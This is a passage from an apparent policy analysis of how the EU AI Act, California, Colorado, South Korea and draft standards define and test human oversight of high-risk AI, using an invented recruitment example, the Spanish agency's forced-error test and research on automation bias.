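The recruiter could instead spend five minutes on each of 72 rejected applications, chosen at random from the original 1,000. On average, these would include three or four of the 50 mistakes, so even a recruiter who caught them all would rescue fewer people than with the quick check. But after some weeks the employer would have a usable estimate of how often the software is wrong. The EU AI Act does not indicate which method is better. Under the UK rules, the applications that nobody read would count as solely automated decisions.

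California's regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's act has no size threshold and also covers nonprofits. If the recruiter looks only at scores, there is no human involvement as California defines it, and the employer would be in breach if it had given applicants no notice and neither an opt-out nor an appeal. The employer might not have to offer the opt-out, because there is an exception for hiring software that works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. The exception does not specify whether software that wrongly rejects 50 people in 1,000 "works".

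**South Korea.** Under the science ministry's reading, an employer that bought the software has no oversight duty, so the example has to assume that the employer built it and supplies it to its sister companies. Even then, the software may not count as high-impact, because a recruiter is involved and the ministry's guidelines cover only fully automated hiring. A company can ask the minister to confirm whether a system is high-impact, according to Shin & Kim. If this one is, the employer would be in breach if it assigned no supervisor, did not publish the supervisor's name and contact details, or kept no documents. The act does not address the 18 seconds or the 35 people.

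In Colorado, the state would presume that the ranking influenced the decisions because the recruiter saw it, and 18 seconds per application would be weak evidence that it didn't. If all 985 rejected applicants lived in Colorado, the employer would have to explain the outcome to them and offer them a human review. It would break the law if it ignored a request without a commercial justification, or if the reviewer just glanced again at the score without opening the application. The act sets no standard for the recruiter's original check.

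If one in twenty of those people asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 16 hours a week, nearly three times as long as the original check. The employer might say that this was not commercially reasonable. The August draft required the employer to prove this. It listed the employer's size, the cost of the review and the harm to the applicant among the factors to weigh, but set no figure for any of them. The 35 people whom the recruiter missed have no particular reason to ask for a review, because their rejections look like everyone else's.

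The legal consequences could depend more on who those 35 people are than on how many there are. If most of them were over 50, the employer could face claims under discrimination law. Under the EU AI Act, the employer might also have to suspend the software and report a serious incident once it discovered the pattern.

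## The case for leaving the structure of oversight open

None of the six laws specifies how long overseers should spend on a case or how many errors they should catch. A good argument for leaving this open is that a legislature writing one law for many kinds of AI cannot know how each system works or how each workplace runs. The legislature should therefore state what oversight has to achieve, let the companies that build and use each system choose the measures, and hold them responsible for the result.

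### One rule for very different systems

Suppose the EU AI Act required a person to spend five minutes reviewing each output before it was used. Many employers could do that for 400 job applications. But if a border system scored the 300 passengers on a flight for risk, one officer would need 25 hours to review the scores. An insulin pump that uses AI to adjust the dose every five minutes would need someone reviewing it day and night, and every adjustment would come five minutes late.

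A rule written for the pump would be just as wrong for the employer. The patient mainly needs an alarm, a limit on the dose and a way to take over. In recruitment, the same arrangement would let software reject applicants by itself unless somebody happened to step in.

The expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 also doubted that one arrangement could suit every system. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) reports that the group thought human intervention in every decision would often be neither possible nor desirable, and that intensive testing could make up for weaker supervision. A fixed structure would prevent companies from compensating in this way. The final Act may not allow it either, because a high-risk system must meet all the requirements for such systems.

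Fixed rules also go out of date. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the Act's oversight duties will first apply in December 2027, so a staffing ratio set in the original proposal would have been more than six years old when it took effect. The proposal did contain one fixed list, an annex of the techniques that counted as AI, which the Commission was to keep up to date. The member states' governments deleted that annex within two years (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022).

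A precise rule can also encourage companies to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. If the law required two minutes of review per application, a recruiter could open each file and wait two minutes without reading it.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that companies will be held accountable for the result. None of the six laws expressly requires an employer to look for the good applicants its recruiter missed, so an employer that never looks will seldom be held accountable for missing them.

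### The product-safety model

Since the 1980s, the EU has regulated many products, including toys and machinery, by setting essential requirements in law and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. For example, the law may require that a toy not choke a small child, while a standard gives the dimensions of a test cylinder that no loose part may fit inside. A manufacturer that departs from the standard must show by other means that its product meets the requirement.

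The scholar Smuha calls the AI Act "product safety legislation at heart" in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, and the European Commission's reasons support that description. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission explained that providers could find technical solutions in standards, other specifications or general engineering knowledge. It called this flexibility "particularly important" because it lets providers choose how to meet the requirements as technology advances. It also expected standards bodies to update standards more easily than legislators could amend a statute.

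The Commission considered separate laws for separate uses of AI, which could have set different oversight duties for recruiters and border guards. It rejected them mainly because they might conflict with one another and take a long time to pass. The wording is open partly because a single law has to cover all these uses.

But a single law can still contain specific rules. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a biometric match, and Annex III lists high-risk uses one by one, so legislators could have added a similar rule for recruitment. Griesel and Matschak think legislators missed a chance to regulate the frequency and scope of human involvement in particular sectors. The variety of AI systems is therefore a strong argument against one oversight structure for all of them, but a much weaker one against a separate structure for each main use.

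The Commission's reason also applies better to some parts of oversight than to others, because it concerns technical solutions, such as how to display a score or build a stop function. The number of recruiters an employer hires is not a technical solution, and the software company has little control over it. Technology may change how much checking a system needs, but that does not explain why the employer alone should decide how much an applicant gets.

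Standards will not fully close this gap, because the presumption of conformity covers the requirements for the system, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. A standard can influence an employer's staffing only indirectly, for instance by leading the software company to specify a second reader in its instructions. In the product-safety model, the manufacturer deals with most dangers before the sale, but much of human oversight happens afterwards, on the customer's premises.

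### How Article 14 changed between 2021 and 2024

The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI listed several possible forms of oversight, according to Griesel and Matschak. A person might have to approve an output before it took effect, review it afterwards, or watch the system in real time. The designers might also build in limits at which the system would hand over to a human. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not require any particular form, except for biometric matches. Instead, it set out what an overseer should be able to do.

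The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amended the proposal separately before negotiating the final text. The table shows the main changes to Article 14.

| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system's capacities and limitations | "Fully understand" them | "Understand" them | "Sufficiently understand" the relevant ones | "Properly understand" the relevant ones |
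| Anomalies | Detect and address them as soon as possible | No mention | Same as Commission | Detect and address them, with no mention of speed |
| Qualification on the overseer's abilities | "As appropriate" | "As appropriate and proportionate" | "As appropriate and proportionate" | "As appropriate and proportionate" |
| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure | Same as Commission | A safe halt, unless stopping would raise the risks or harm performance | A safe halt, with no exception |
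| Biometric matches | Two people confirm | Two people confirm separately, with possible exemptions for police, border and asylum authorities | Two people with competence, training and authority confirm | Combines the Council's and Parliament's changes |

A strict reading of the word "fully" could have made many systems unlawful, because not even the people who trained a large neural network fully understand its limitations. Griesel and Matschak give this as the likely reason for Parliament's softer wording. The Council of the European Union said only that it had made many of the high-risk requirements "more technically feasible and less burdensome". Its examples concerned data quality and small companies' paperwork, so its motive for changing the rule on understanding also has to be inferred.

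The Council said it wanted to give law enforcement authorities an "appropriate level of flexibility" in using high-risk systems, subject to safeguards. CDT, a digital rights organisation, objected that the Council had created exemptions from the high-risk requirements for law enforcement and migration authorities. The governments in the Council had a practical interest in the exemption, whatever its merits, because they also run the police forces and border agencies that would have needed a second person to check each match.

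Some amendments made the article stricter. Parliament added that the two people who confirm a match must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the Council added that they must confirm it separately. Parliament also wanted oversight measures to reflect a system's risks, level of automation and context, and the final text largely adopts this. A provider therefore cannot justify weak oversight of a dangerous system by pointing to what is usual for harmless ones.

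The rule on stopping the system shows the risk of a fixed requirement. If software monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery, switching it off may be more dangerous than leaving it on. Parliament's exception covered such cases, but the negotiators removed it, and Griesel and Matschak cannot see why. The provider would now have to rely on the words "as appropriate and proportionate", which are vague but at least allow for cases like this one.

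Parliament also lost an amendment that could have affected staffing. It would have required deployers to ensure that overseers were properly qualified and had "the necessary resources" to supervise the system effectively. The final Article 26 refers instead to "the necessary support". Time is a resource, so Parliament's wording would have given an authority a stronger case against an employer that rushes its recruiter.

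The negotiators also dropped Parliament's proposal that providers make overseers specifically aware of automation bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. According to Griesel and Matschak, the negotiators made it part of the general duty on AI literacy, which the EU then weakened in July 2026.

### Cost and politics in the EU

In the Commission's consultation on the white paper, 85% of respondents rated human oversight important or very important. The harder question was how much companies should have to pay for it. The Commission counted the time people spend on oversight as an annual cost to businesses and public authorities that use high-risk AI, and estimated that the Act as a whole would cost between €100 million and €500 million by 2025.

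The European Commission said it had chosen an option that kept compliance costs "to a minimum", so that higher prices would not slow the adoption of AI unnecessarily. It also had to justify the Act's restrictions on the freedom to conduct a business, a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and argued that they went no further than necessary. A compulsory ratio of recruiters to applications would have been harder to defend on both grounds, because it would have imposed a visible cost on every employer that used hiring software.

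Cost is a legitimate reason for open wording, but it is different from the argument about expertise. Letting employers choose the measures should improve oversight if they know best how to oversee their software, but will tend to reduce it if they mainly want to save money. The Commission relied on both reasons without separating them.

### California, South Korea and Colorado

California's privacy agency began drafting rules on automated decisions in 2023. Its early drafts covered software that helped a person decide, and a later version covered technology that "substantially facilitated" human decision-making. In 2025, after businesses objected, the agency narrowed the rules to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which excludes software whose output a person properly reviews.

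*FSOR Appendix B*, part of the California Privacy Protection Agency's final statement of reasons, contains the agency's replies to public comments on the change. The agency explained that automated decisions without human involvement carry a higher risk, and that the definition had to work in many industries and factual situations. It also said that it had removed references to artificial intelligence to make the rules simpler to implement. It did not say that it had yielded to business. Several businesses welcomed the narrower definition as more workable, so the objections very probably mattered, but that is an inference from the order of events.

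Critics told the agency that the new wording would let companies avoid the rules by adding a token human. They wanted the rules to require that reviewers have enough "authority, resources, and time", and suggested guidelines on how many tasks one person should handle. The agency refused, calling its test "a clear performance-based standard" and saying that the duty to analyse the software's output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources.

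This is one of the clearest official defences of open wording. On the agency's reading, a recruiter given ten seconds per application may not have analysed anything, and the employer cannot defend itself by showing that no rule forbids ten-second reviews. But the agency used the word "performance" loosely. Its test concerns how the reviewer reaches a decision, so a recruiter could pass it while missing most of the software's errors.

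South Korea's government was more direct about wanting light rules. In September 2025, the science ministry presented a draft enforcement decree for the AI Basic Act. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* quotes a ministry official promising "only the minimum necessary regulations", applied flexibly. The official said that more than 80 private-sector experts had worked on the draft and that the ministry had held 74 meetings to collect opinions.

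The ministry also planned to accept compliance with similar duties in other laws, which makes sense for products such as medical devices that already have their own safety rules. However, the official's promise was about the whole decree. The National Assembly had already passed the Act, including the short phrase on human management and oversight, in December 2024. The ministry's remarks therefore explain why the decree added little to that phrase, but not why legislators kept it so short.

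Colorado replaced its 2024 act before the main duties took effect, so it had less time to test its original approach. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's account, attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to limit state AI laws. A bipartisan committee of legislators recommended the new approach. The replacement removed the requirements for risk management and impact assessments, the explicit duty of care, and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general.

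Goodwin argues that companies may keep many of these practices anyway. Under the new act, developers and deployers share liability for discrimination according to their relative fault, and neither can use a contract to pass its share to the other. A software company could defend itself more easily if it had tested its ranking for bias, as could an employer that had checked how its recruiters used the ranking. This is close to the ideal behind open wording, in which the law assigns responsibility for harm and companies decide how to avoid it. However, it works only for discrimination that somebody can prove, so it would not help a qualified applicant whom the software rejected at random.

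Lighter laws do not necessarily leave the structure of oversight open. Colorado's 2026 act dropped most of the duties on internal governance but defined human review in more detail than most comparable laws. California likewise narrowed the scope of its rules while specifying what counts as human involvement. Business objections in both states led mainly to fewer duties or fewer covered systems, which does not show that legislators thought an open structure would produce better oversight.

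### Public choices in private hands

Critics of the product-safety model object that it lets private bodies make public decisions. Deciding how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable is partly a question of fairness, which engineers have no special authority to answer. Griesel and Matschak point to the lack of consumer organisations in private standard-setting. They also doubt that a single standard can suit many different high-risk systems, so the argument about insulin pumps and hiring also applies to the standards.

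The European Commission tried to meet part of this objection. Its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) listed human oversight among ten subjects for CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. It required them to involve civil society groups and small companies, obtain expertise in fundamental rights, and give the Commission evidence that they had done so. They also had to report any undue interference that threatened the public interest.

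These conditions would give outsiders a place in the discussion, but not necessarily much influence. A standards committee may meet for years, and a company that sells recruitment software has more reason to pay someone to attend than a charity for older workers does. The same draft called for "objectively verifiable criteria" for compliance, which the Act lacks. If the committees set such criteria for human oversight, they will make some of the choices that legislators avoided.

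Defenders can reply that the standards are voluntary. Griesel and Matschak add that rejected applicants and their lawyers can at least examine them, because the Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards must be free to read. But most providers will probably follow a standard that offers a presumption of conformity, because otherwise they have to interpret "effectively" themselves and hope that the authorities agree.

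The Commission could also write common specifications itself, which would put a public institution in charge, but the Council's amendments limited its discretion to do so. The governments thus made the private bodies more important when they could have kept a stronger public alternative. Decisions about the employer's own staffing are even more private, because the standards reach them only indirectly and the employer makes them alone.

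### Complaints from companies

Many companies complain about open wording, even though it should please them. In California, twelve comments called the requirement of human involvement too vague. Some businesses worried that a reviewer could never consider all the "relevant" information and wanted the word "necessary" instead. Others asked how the California Privacy Protection Agency would judge human involvement in a company with few staff. The agency replied that reviewers need not examine all information and that no further clarification was needed.

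The EU has a similar problem. The Commission promised that the Act would create legal certainty, but Griesel and Matschak find that it does not explain terms such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "circumstances". They accept that the Act places responsibility on the parties best able to ensure oversight, the provider and deployer, but think it "more than questionable" whether such flexibility suits high-risk systems. A company could spend heavily on oversight and still learn from a court years later that it had not done enough.

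The clarifications businesses sought in California would mostly have reduced their duties, so these complaints do not mean that they want a fixed structure. One suggestion was that a reviewer should only need the knowledge to analyse outputs when appropriate, without having to review each result. Another was that following an internal protocol should be enough, roughly the defence that failed for Uber in Amsterdam. None of the comments in this group included a request for the agency to set a minimum review time.

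Guidance, such as worked examples for recruitment, could reduce the uncertainty without fixing one structure for everyone. That would help small employers most. A large company can pay lawyers to decide what "necessary support" means and to defend that interpretation in court. A firm with one recruiter may prefer a clear numerical requirement, even a strict one, because it can work out the cost of complying.

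## What the draft European standard and official guidance add

The EU's legislators left much of the detail on oversight to standards and guidance, so the AI Act's open wording is easier to defend if those documents provide it in time. One year before the first oversight duties apply, providers have a draft European standard on human oversight and a guide from Spain's AI agency. As in the United Kingdom and South Korea, most of the practical detail is in documents that are unfinished or not binding.

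### How a standard gains legal effect

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to develop standards, and they gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers but do not write the drafts.

A finished draft goes to the Commission for comment and then to a public enquiry, where national standards bodies vote and comment. A formal vote on a revised text normally follows. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks whether it satisfies the legal requirements in the Act that it is meant to cover and, if so, cites it in the Official Journal. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describes this check as a duty.

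Citing a standard shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose an authority thinks no recruiter could effectively oversee a certain ranking tool. If the software company has followed a cited oversight standard, the authority has to prove that the tool still falls short of Article 14. A demanding standard would make "effectively" more precise, but a weak one could leave applicants worse off than no standard at all, because it would protect companies that met only its minimal requirements.

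### The vote that drafts may skip

The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's research service. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted an emergency package, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

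Skipping the vote saves time but makes comments less useful, because when a draft passes its enquiry, the committee will address the comments only in the next version of the standard. Even if a trade union made a good case for limiting reviewers' caseloads, the first version could appear unchanged, and providers could be relying on that version when the Act's duties begin.

A draft standard that fails its enquiry goes through more revision. The first of these standards to reach that stage, on quality management, had not won enough support by January 2026, measured either by the number of national bodies or by the population they represent. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) counts 1,288 comments on the draft. The committee set aside five days in March to discuss disputed responses. The standard was published by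 July, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its citation on 19 October, almost nine months after the enquiry closed.

If the oversight standard takes just as long, the Official Journal will cite it in about July 2027, five months before the first high-risk duties apply. Providers can prepare from the draft, but its requirements may change.

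The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission has proposed cutting the average time for setting European standards in general from six years to four, and clarifying when it may use common specifications instead. Four years is still longer than the EU took to pass the AI Act after the Commission proposed it in 2021. This weakens the argument that standards keep up with technology better than statutes, although revising an existing standard may be faster than writing a new one.

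Developing the AI standards quickly also conflicts with keeping the process open. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What the draft on human oversight covers

The draft is called prEN 18229-3. In February 2026 a single draft covered human oversight, logging and transparency. By July the committee had divided it into three, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. In Germany the public enquiry on the oversight part ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result by early December.

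The full text costs at least €105.20 from DIN, Germany's standards body, but anyone can read the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The list shows which subjects the draft covers, but not what it requires on each. Standards usually mix requirements ("shall") with recommendations ("should"), and a heading does not show which kind follows.

The draft groups oversight measures into three categories:

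- *retrospective review*;
- *alert-triggered intervention*;
- *continuous monitoring*.

In recruitment, a manager might reread some of last week's rejections, a recruiter might step in when the software flags an unusual ranking, or someone might watch the results as they come in. These arrangements are more specific than Article 14, which lists the abilities overseers need but not ways of organising their work.

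Other headings cover matters that the Act does not mention. One is the "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to step in before harm occurs. Another is "overload and conflict". "Overload" probably refers to overseers with too much to do, but "conflict" could mean conflicting alerts or instructions, or conflicts of interest. A third covers cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

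The draft also treats testing for automation bias separately from awareness of it. A requirement to test would go well beyond Article 14 and would give authorities something to examine besides an on-screen warning. But the passages on awareness and testing share a single page with the start of the next topic, which leaves little room for a detailed method. The passage on overload is similarly short. It could still be strict, for example by requiring every provider to set and justify a maximum caseload, but the contents list does not indicate a common maximum for all providers.

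The part on remote biometric identification is more detailed, with separate headings on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches, the review process and its interface, the competence of reviewers, and "reviewer independence mechanisms". The text under this last heading could settle whether the second person may know what the first concluded, which Article 14 leaves open. No heading mentions independence for overseers of other systems, so the draft, like the Act, may set stricter oversight rules for biometric matches than for anything else.

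### What this leaves for deployers

*AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI, says the draft is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. In the recruiting case, that means the software company. It also describes the draft as not specific to any sector, so the same text has to cover both hiring software and medical devices.

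The draft does reach employers indirectly. Its part on measures that deployers carry out has headings on the conditions for those measures and on "limitations on residual risk". If these limitations restrict how much risk a provider may leave for deployers to manage, they would correct a weakness in Article 14, which does not rank built-in safeguards above tasks left to the deployer. Other headings cover training material for overseers and the instructions for use, which Article 26 requires deployers to follow.

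Suppose the software company tests its product and finds that recruiters miss many more errors after checking 200 applications in a day. It could write that limit into its instructions. An employer with 1,200 applications a week would then need six recruiter-days to check them all, instead of the six hours in the invented example above. This is probably the most effective way for the standard to influence staffing, but it works only if the company chooses to look for such a limit or the standard requires it to. A company that sells software by promising to save recruiters' time has little reason to volunteer a limit.

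An international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, may offer more general advice, but it was still in development in July 2026. Following it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### The Spanish guide and its forced-error test

In December 2025 Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, issued a guide to Article 14 that addresses deployers as well as providers (AESIA, 2025). The agency developed it with companies and experts in a pilot "sandbox", a programme in which firms try out new rules under supervision. The guide is not binding, and the agency presents it as provisional until harmonised standards are available. Its two running examples, both invented, are a smart insulin pump and a system that proposes how much public aid a family should receive.

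The most original suggestion is a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds into the system to deliberately produce some wrong outputs. The deployer switches it on before the system goes live and again during training, then analyses how its staff respond. In the pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In the other example, an official has to spot an amount of aid that does not fit the family's income and needs.

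This is closer to a performance test than anything in the six laws compared earlier, because it measures whether the overseer catches errors. An employer could plant some well-qualified applicants among the rejections and count how many the recruiter restored. The count would give the employer evidence about mistakes that its records normally don't show.

AESIA does not set a pass mark, a number of planted errors or a consequence for poor results. A test with few planted errors gives only an imprecise estimate of a recruiter's true success rate. If she catches three out of ten, that rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If she catches 30 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 21% to 40%. A recruiter who misses most errors could therefore pass a short test, and one who catches most of them could fail it.

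The agency restricts the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use might cause a real mistake. This restriction is sensible for insulin, but it makes the results less realistic. A recruiter who knows that some outputs are false will probably read more carefully than she would during ordinary work. The choice of errors also affects the results. AESIA's examples are fairly conspicuous, whereas hiring software may rank a good applicant slightly too low for reasons that nobody can see. The provider knows its product best but has an incentive to plant errors that are easy to find.

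AESIA makes two other suggestions that would help an authority after the system goes live. It recommends that training end with an evaluation of what people have learned, and that the system log both what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally decided. Article 14 does not require this logging. With the log, an employer could see that its recruiter had changed none of the system's rankings in a month, although the log would not show whether any of them should have been changed.

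The table matches both documents to the questions the laws leave open. For the draft standard, it lists only subjects that appear in the headings.

| Question left open by the laws | Draft standard | AESIA's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case and caseload | Reaction time; overload | No figures |
| Number of overseers | No heading outside biometric identification | No figures |
| Independence of the overseer | Biometric identification only | Not covered |
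| Forming a view before seeing the output | No heading | Not covered |
| Share of errors to catch | Testing for automation bias | Forced-error test without a pass mark |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | No heading | Not covered |
| Who checks the overseer's work | Review of oversight assignments | Evaluation after training; log of proposals and final decisions |

The claim that the missing detail comes later is therefore partly right. The two documents cover testing and workload, which most of the laws do not, but neither is known to contain a number that an employer could be held to.

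### In the loop or on the loop

The documents also do not settle the more basic question of whether Article 14 requires a person to approve each output or to supervise a process that runs without such approval.

AESIA usually recommends a person in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many decisions to make. For example, a doctor validates each dose before the patient refills the pump, and an official examines each family's application. The agency considers a person on the loop "not particularly recommended" in such cases, because harm to someone's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

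Baum and Laux read the article the other way, in line with their view that oversight is always done on the loop. They take "effectively" to require someone who is prepared to monitor the system and able to correct it, but who need not take part in every decision. A doctor who must approve every dose, for example, may be too involved in the process to notice that the proposed doses have been drifting upwards for weeks.

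Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions. AESIA uses "on the loop" for a person who steps in after the system has acted. Baum and Laux also include someone who watches in real time and can stop an output before it takes effect. AESIA's worry about irreversible harm is a strong objection to stepping in afterward, but a much weaker one to live supervision if the person has enough time to react.

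The draft standard seems closer to Baum and Laux's view. None of its three categories is named after prior approval, and "retrospective review" sounds like the arrangement that AESIA advises against. But that name doesn't specify when the review happens. If an employer holds all rejections until Friday and a manager reviews them before they go out, Baum and Laux would treat this as real-time oversight with a delay, because the manager can still change each result. If the rejections have already gone out, the manager can mainly improve the next batch. Only the draft's full text could show whether it treats these arrangements differently.

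The wording of Article 14 supports both readings. It refers to systems that give recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons", which implies that some overseers also make the decisions. But it also requires that overseers be able to "reverse" an output, which makes most sense if the output has already taken effect. Legislators would hardly have needed to require prior approval specifically for biometric matches if they had wanted it for every high-risk system.

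The article is probably best read as prescribing no single position and making the choice depend on how much harm an error can do before somebody corrects it. An employer can reverse a mistaken rejection if the job is still open, for example, but nobody can withdraw an injected dose. This reading fits the requirement that oversight measures be commensurate with risk, autonomy and context.

Some systems act too fast for either arrangement. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. No supervisor could step in, but a person could set the braking thresholds in advance and adjust them after studying how the car behaves. Baum and Laux call this "anticipatory" involvement and do not assume that it always counts as human oversight. The draft has a heading on infeasible real-time intervention, so the standards committee seems to have faced the same problem, which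 AESIA's preference for approval does not solve.

The choice determines whether an employer's recruiter must review all 1,200 applications or can study a sample closely. But the rejections she never considers would probably count as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so the AI Act may allow an arrangement that data protection law restricts.

A large employer can avoid the dilemma by having one recruiter decide on individual applications and someone independent review the overall results. Baum and Laux suggest a third layer that checks compliance with the law and the organisation's own rules. A firm with only one recruiter cannot divide the work this way. AESIA leaves the choice of position to the deployer and asks the provider to supply the technical means, so the small firm would have to settle the legal question alone.

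### The Commission's promised guidelines

The Commission could resolve some of this in the guidelines it has yet to issue under Article 96 of the Act. These must cover both the high-risk requirements and the duties of deployers, so they could address Article 26 directly, which the standard cannot do. The Commission could explain, for instance, whether "necessary support" includes enough time to read an application, and whether an employer must check its recruiter's work.

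The Commission does not appear to have published these guidelines by early December 2026. It has issued guidelines on the Act's prohibited practices and on its definition of an AI system, and its draft guidelines on high-risk classification cover which systems are subject to the duties but not how to oversee them. Guidelines do not bind the courts, so even a clear statement on workload would leave some legal risk. But it would help a small employer plan its staffing before December 2027, and an authority could cite it against an employer that gave its recruiter 18 seconds per application.

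## The case for prescribing and testing oversight

Some researchers want the law or the standards to settle more of these questions. They argue that a duty of effective oversight means little until companies know what counts as effective and how to demonstrate it. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". An employer that gives its recruiter 18 seconds per application could claim that this is the best arrangement available, and an authority would have no standard for rejecting that claim.

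The main proposals mostly offer a definition that courts could apply, or ways to check whether an overseer can do the job. None sets a single staffing ratio for every kind of AI.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

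- *causal power*: she can change the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it;
- *self-control*: she can choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the work;
- *fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risks, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

A recruiter lacks causal power if the software discards her changes overnight, and she lacks epistemic access if she sees scores but no applications. Her self-control may fail in the fifth hour of a dull task. Her intentions may not fit her role if, in a conflict that Sterz and colleagues describe, she must both prevent unfairness and invite only the candidates who look strongest on paper.

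The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. On this account, an employer that denies its recruiter the time or information she needs cannot fairly blame her for the errors she misses.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers many of the same points, but Sterz and colleagues call its list of abilities a loose collection. The list ranges from a concrete stop button to a vague "understanding", and barely addresses intentions. It also omits the system's input. A recruiter might interpret a score correctly without knowing that the software never received the applicant's covering letter.

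Sterz and colleagues link the conditions to 16 practical factors. Time pressure, for instance, reduces what an overseer can know and, in extreme cases, do. These factors would help a court ask the right questions about the 18 seconds, but would not answer them. The definition relies on words such as "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues defend because different systems need different levels of oversight, but they leave open how much effectiveness is enough.

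*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a group that includes some of the same researchers, defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. At the least demanding level, the person takes over when the system fails. Catching the system's errors is more demanding, and the most demanding level is for the person and the system together to outperform either alone. This definition is easier to test than the four conditions, but the conditions are more useful to an employer trying to understand why its oversight failed the test.

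### Safeguards that assume the overseer may fail

While the Act was still a draft, Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed designing oversight around distrust of the overseer, who may lack competence or have reasons to do the job badly. Democracies apply similar distrust to their officials by limiting terms of office, dividing powers and letting citizens go to court, and people can trust the institutions partly because of these precautions.

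Laux drew six principles from this tradition, mainly for public bodies. A public body would have to justify its use of AI, ideally with evidence that its overseers are competent. It would rotate outside auditors so that they don't rely on repeat business. Groups would make some decisions, to reduce the effect of one person's bias or bad motive. Different institutions would check one another. People affected could appeal or sue, and the public could see how the oversight works and how overseers perform in tests.

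The principles can conflict. Rotation removes auditors just as they gain experience, and groups sometimes amplify their members' mistakes. Two people are usually too few to gain much from pooling their judgment, so Laux thought the Act's two-person rule for biometric matches would need a third person if its aim was greater competence. Gaube and colleagues tested a template for documenting oversight on a hiring case and found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

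A firm with one recruiter could not adopt most of this, though it could still offer appeals and disclose how it checks its software.

### Who must answer for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that the provider's measures must make automation bias less likely, that an on-screen warning is not enough, and that if the bias occurs, that could be evidence of a breach.

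The duty falls expressly on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Psychologists link the bias to tiredness, workload, training and the work environment, as well as screen design. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the employer decides how many applications a recruiter must check in a morning.

To close this gap, Laux and Ruschemeier would interpret the competence and training that Article 26 requires of overseers as including awareness of automation bias, to the extent that the deployer controls its causes. That reading is plausible, but an employer could object that legislators mentioned automation bias in Article 14 and left it out of Article 26.

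Laux and Ruschemeier consider the Act's focus on awareness too narrow because some useful remedies do not involve awareness. Halving the recruiter's workload, for example, may reduce her overreliance without teaching her anything about it.

An authority would also struggle to prove that the bias had occurred, because a single decision proves little, as is also true under Colorado's rule against defaulting to the software. Re-enacting the recruiter's work as an experiment would probably cost too much for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine her working conditions and check the time stamps of her decisions for signs of inattention.

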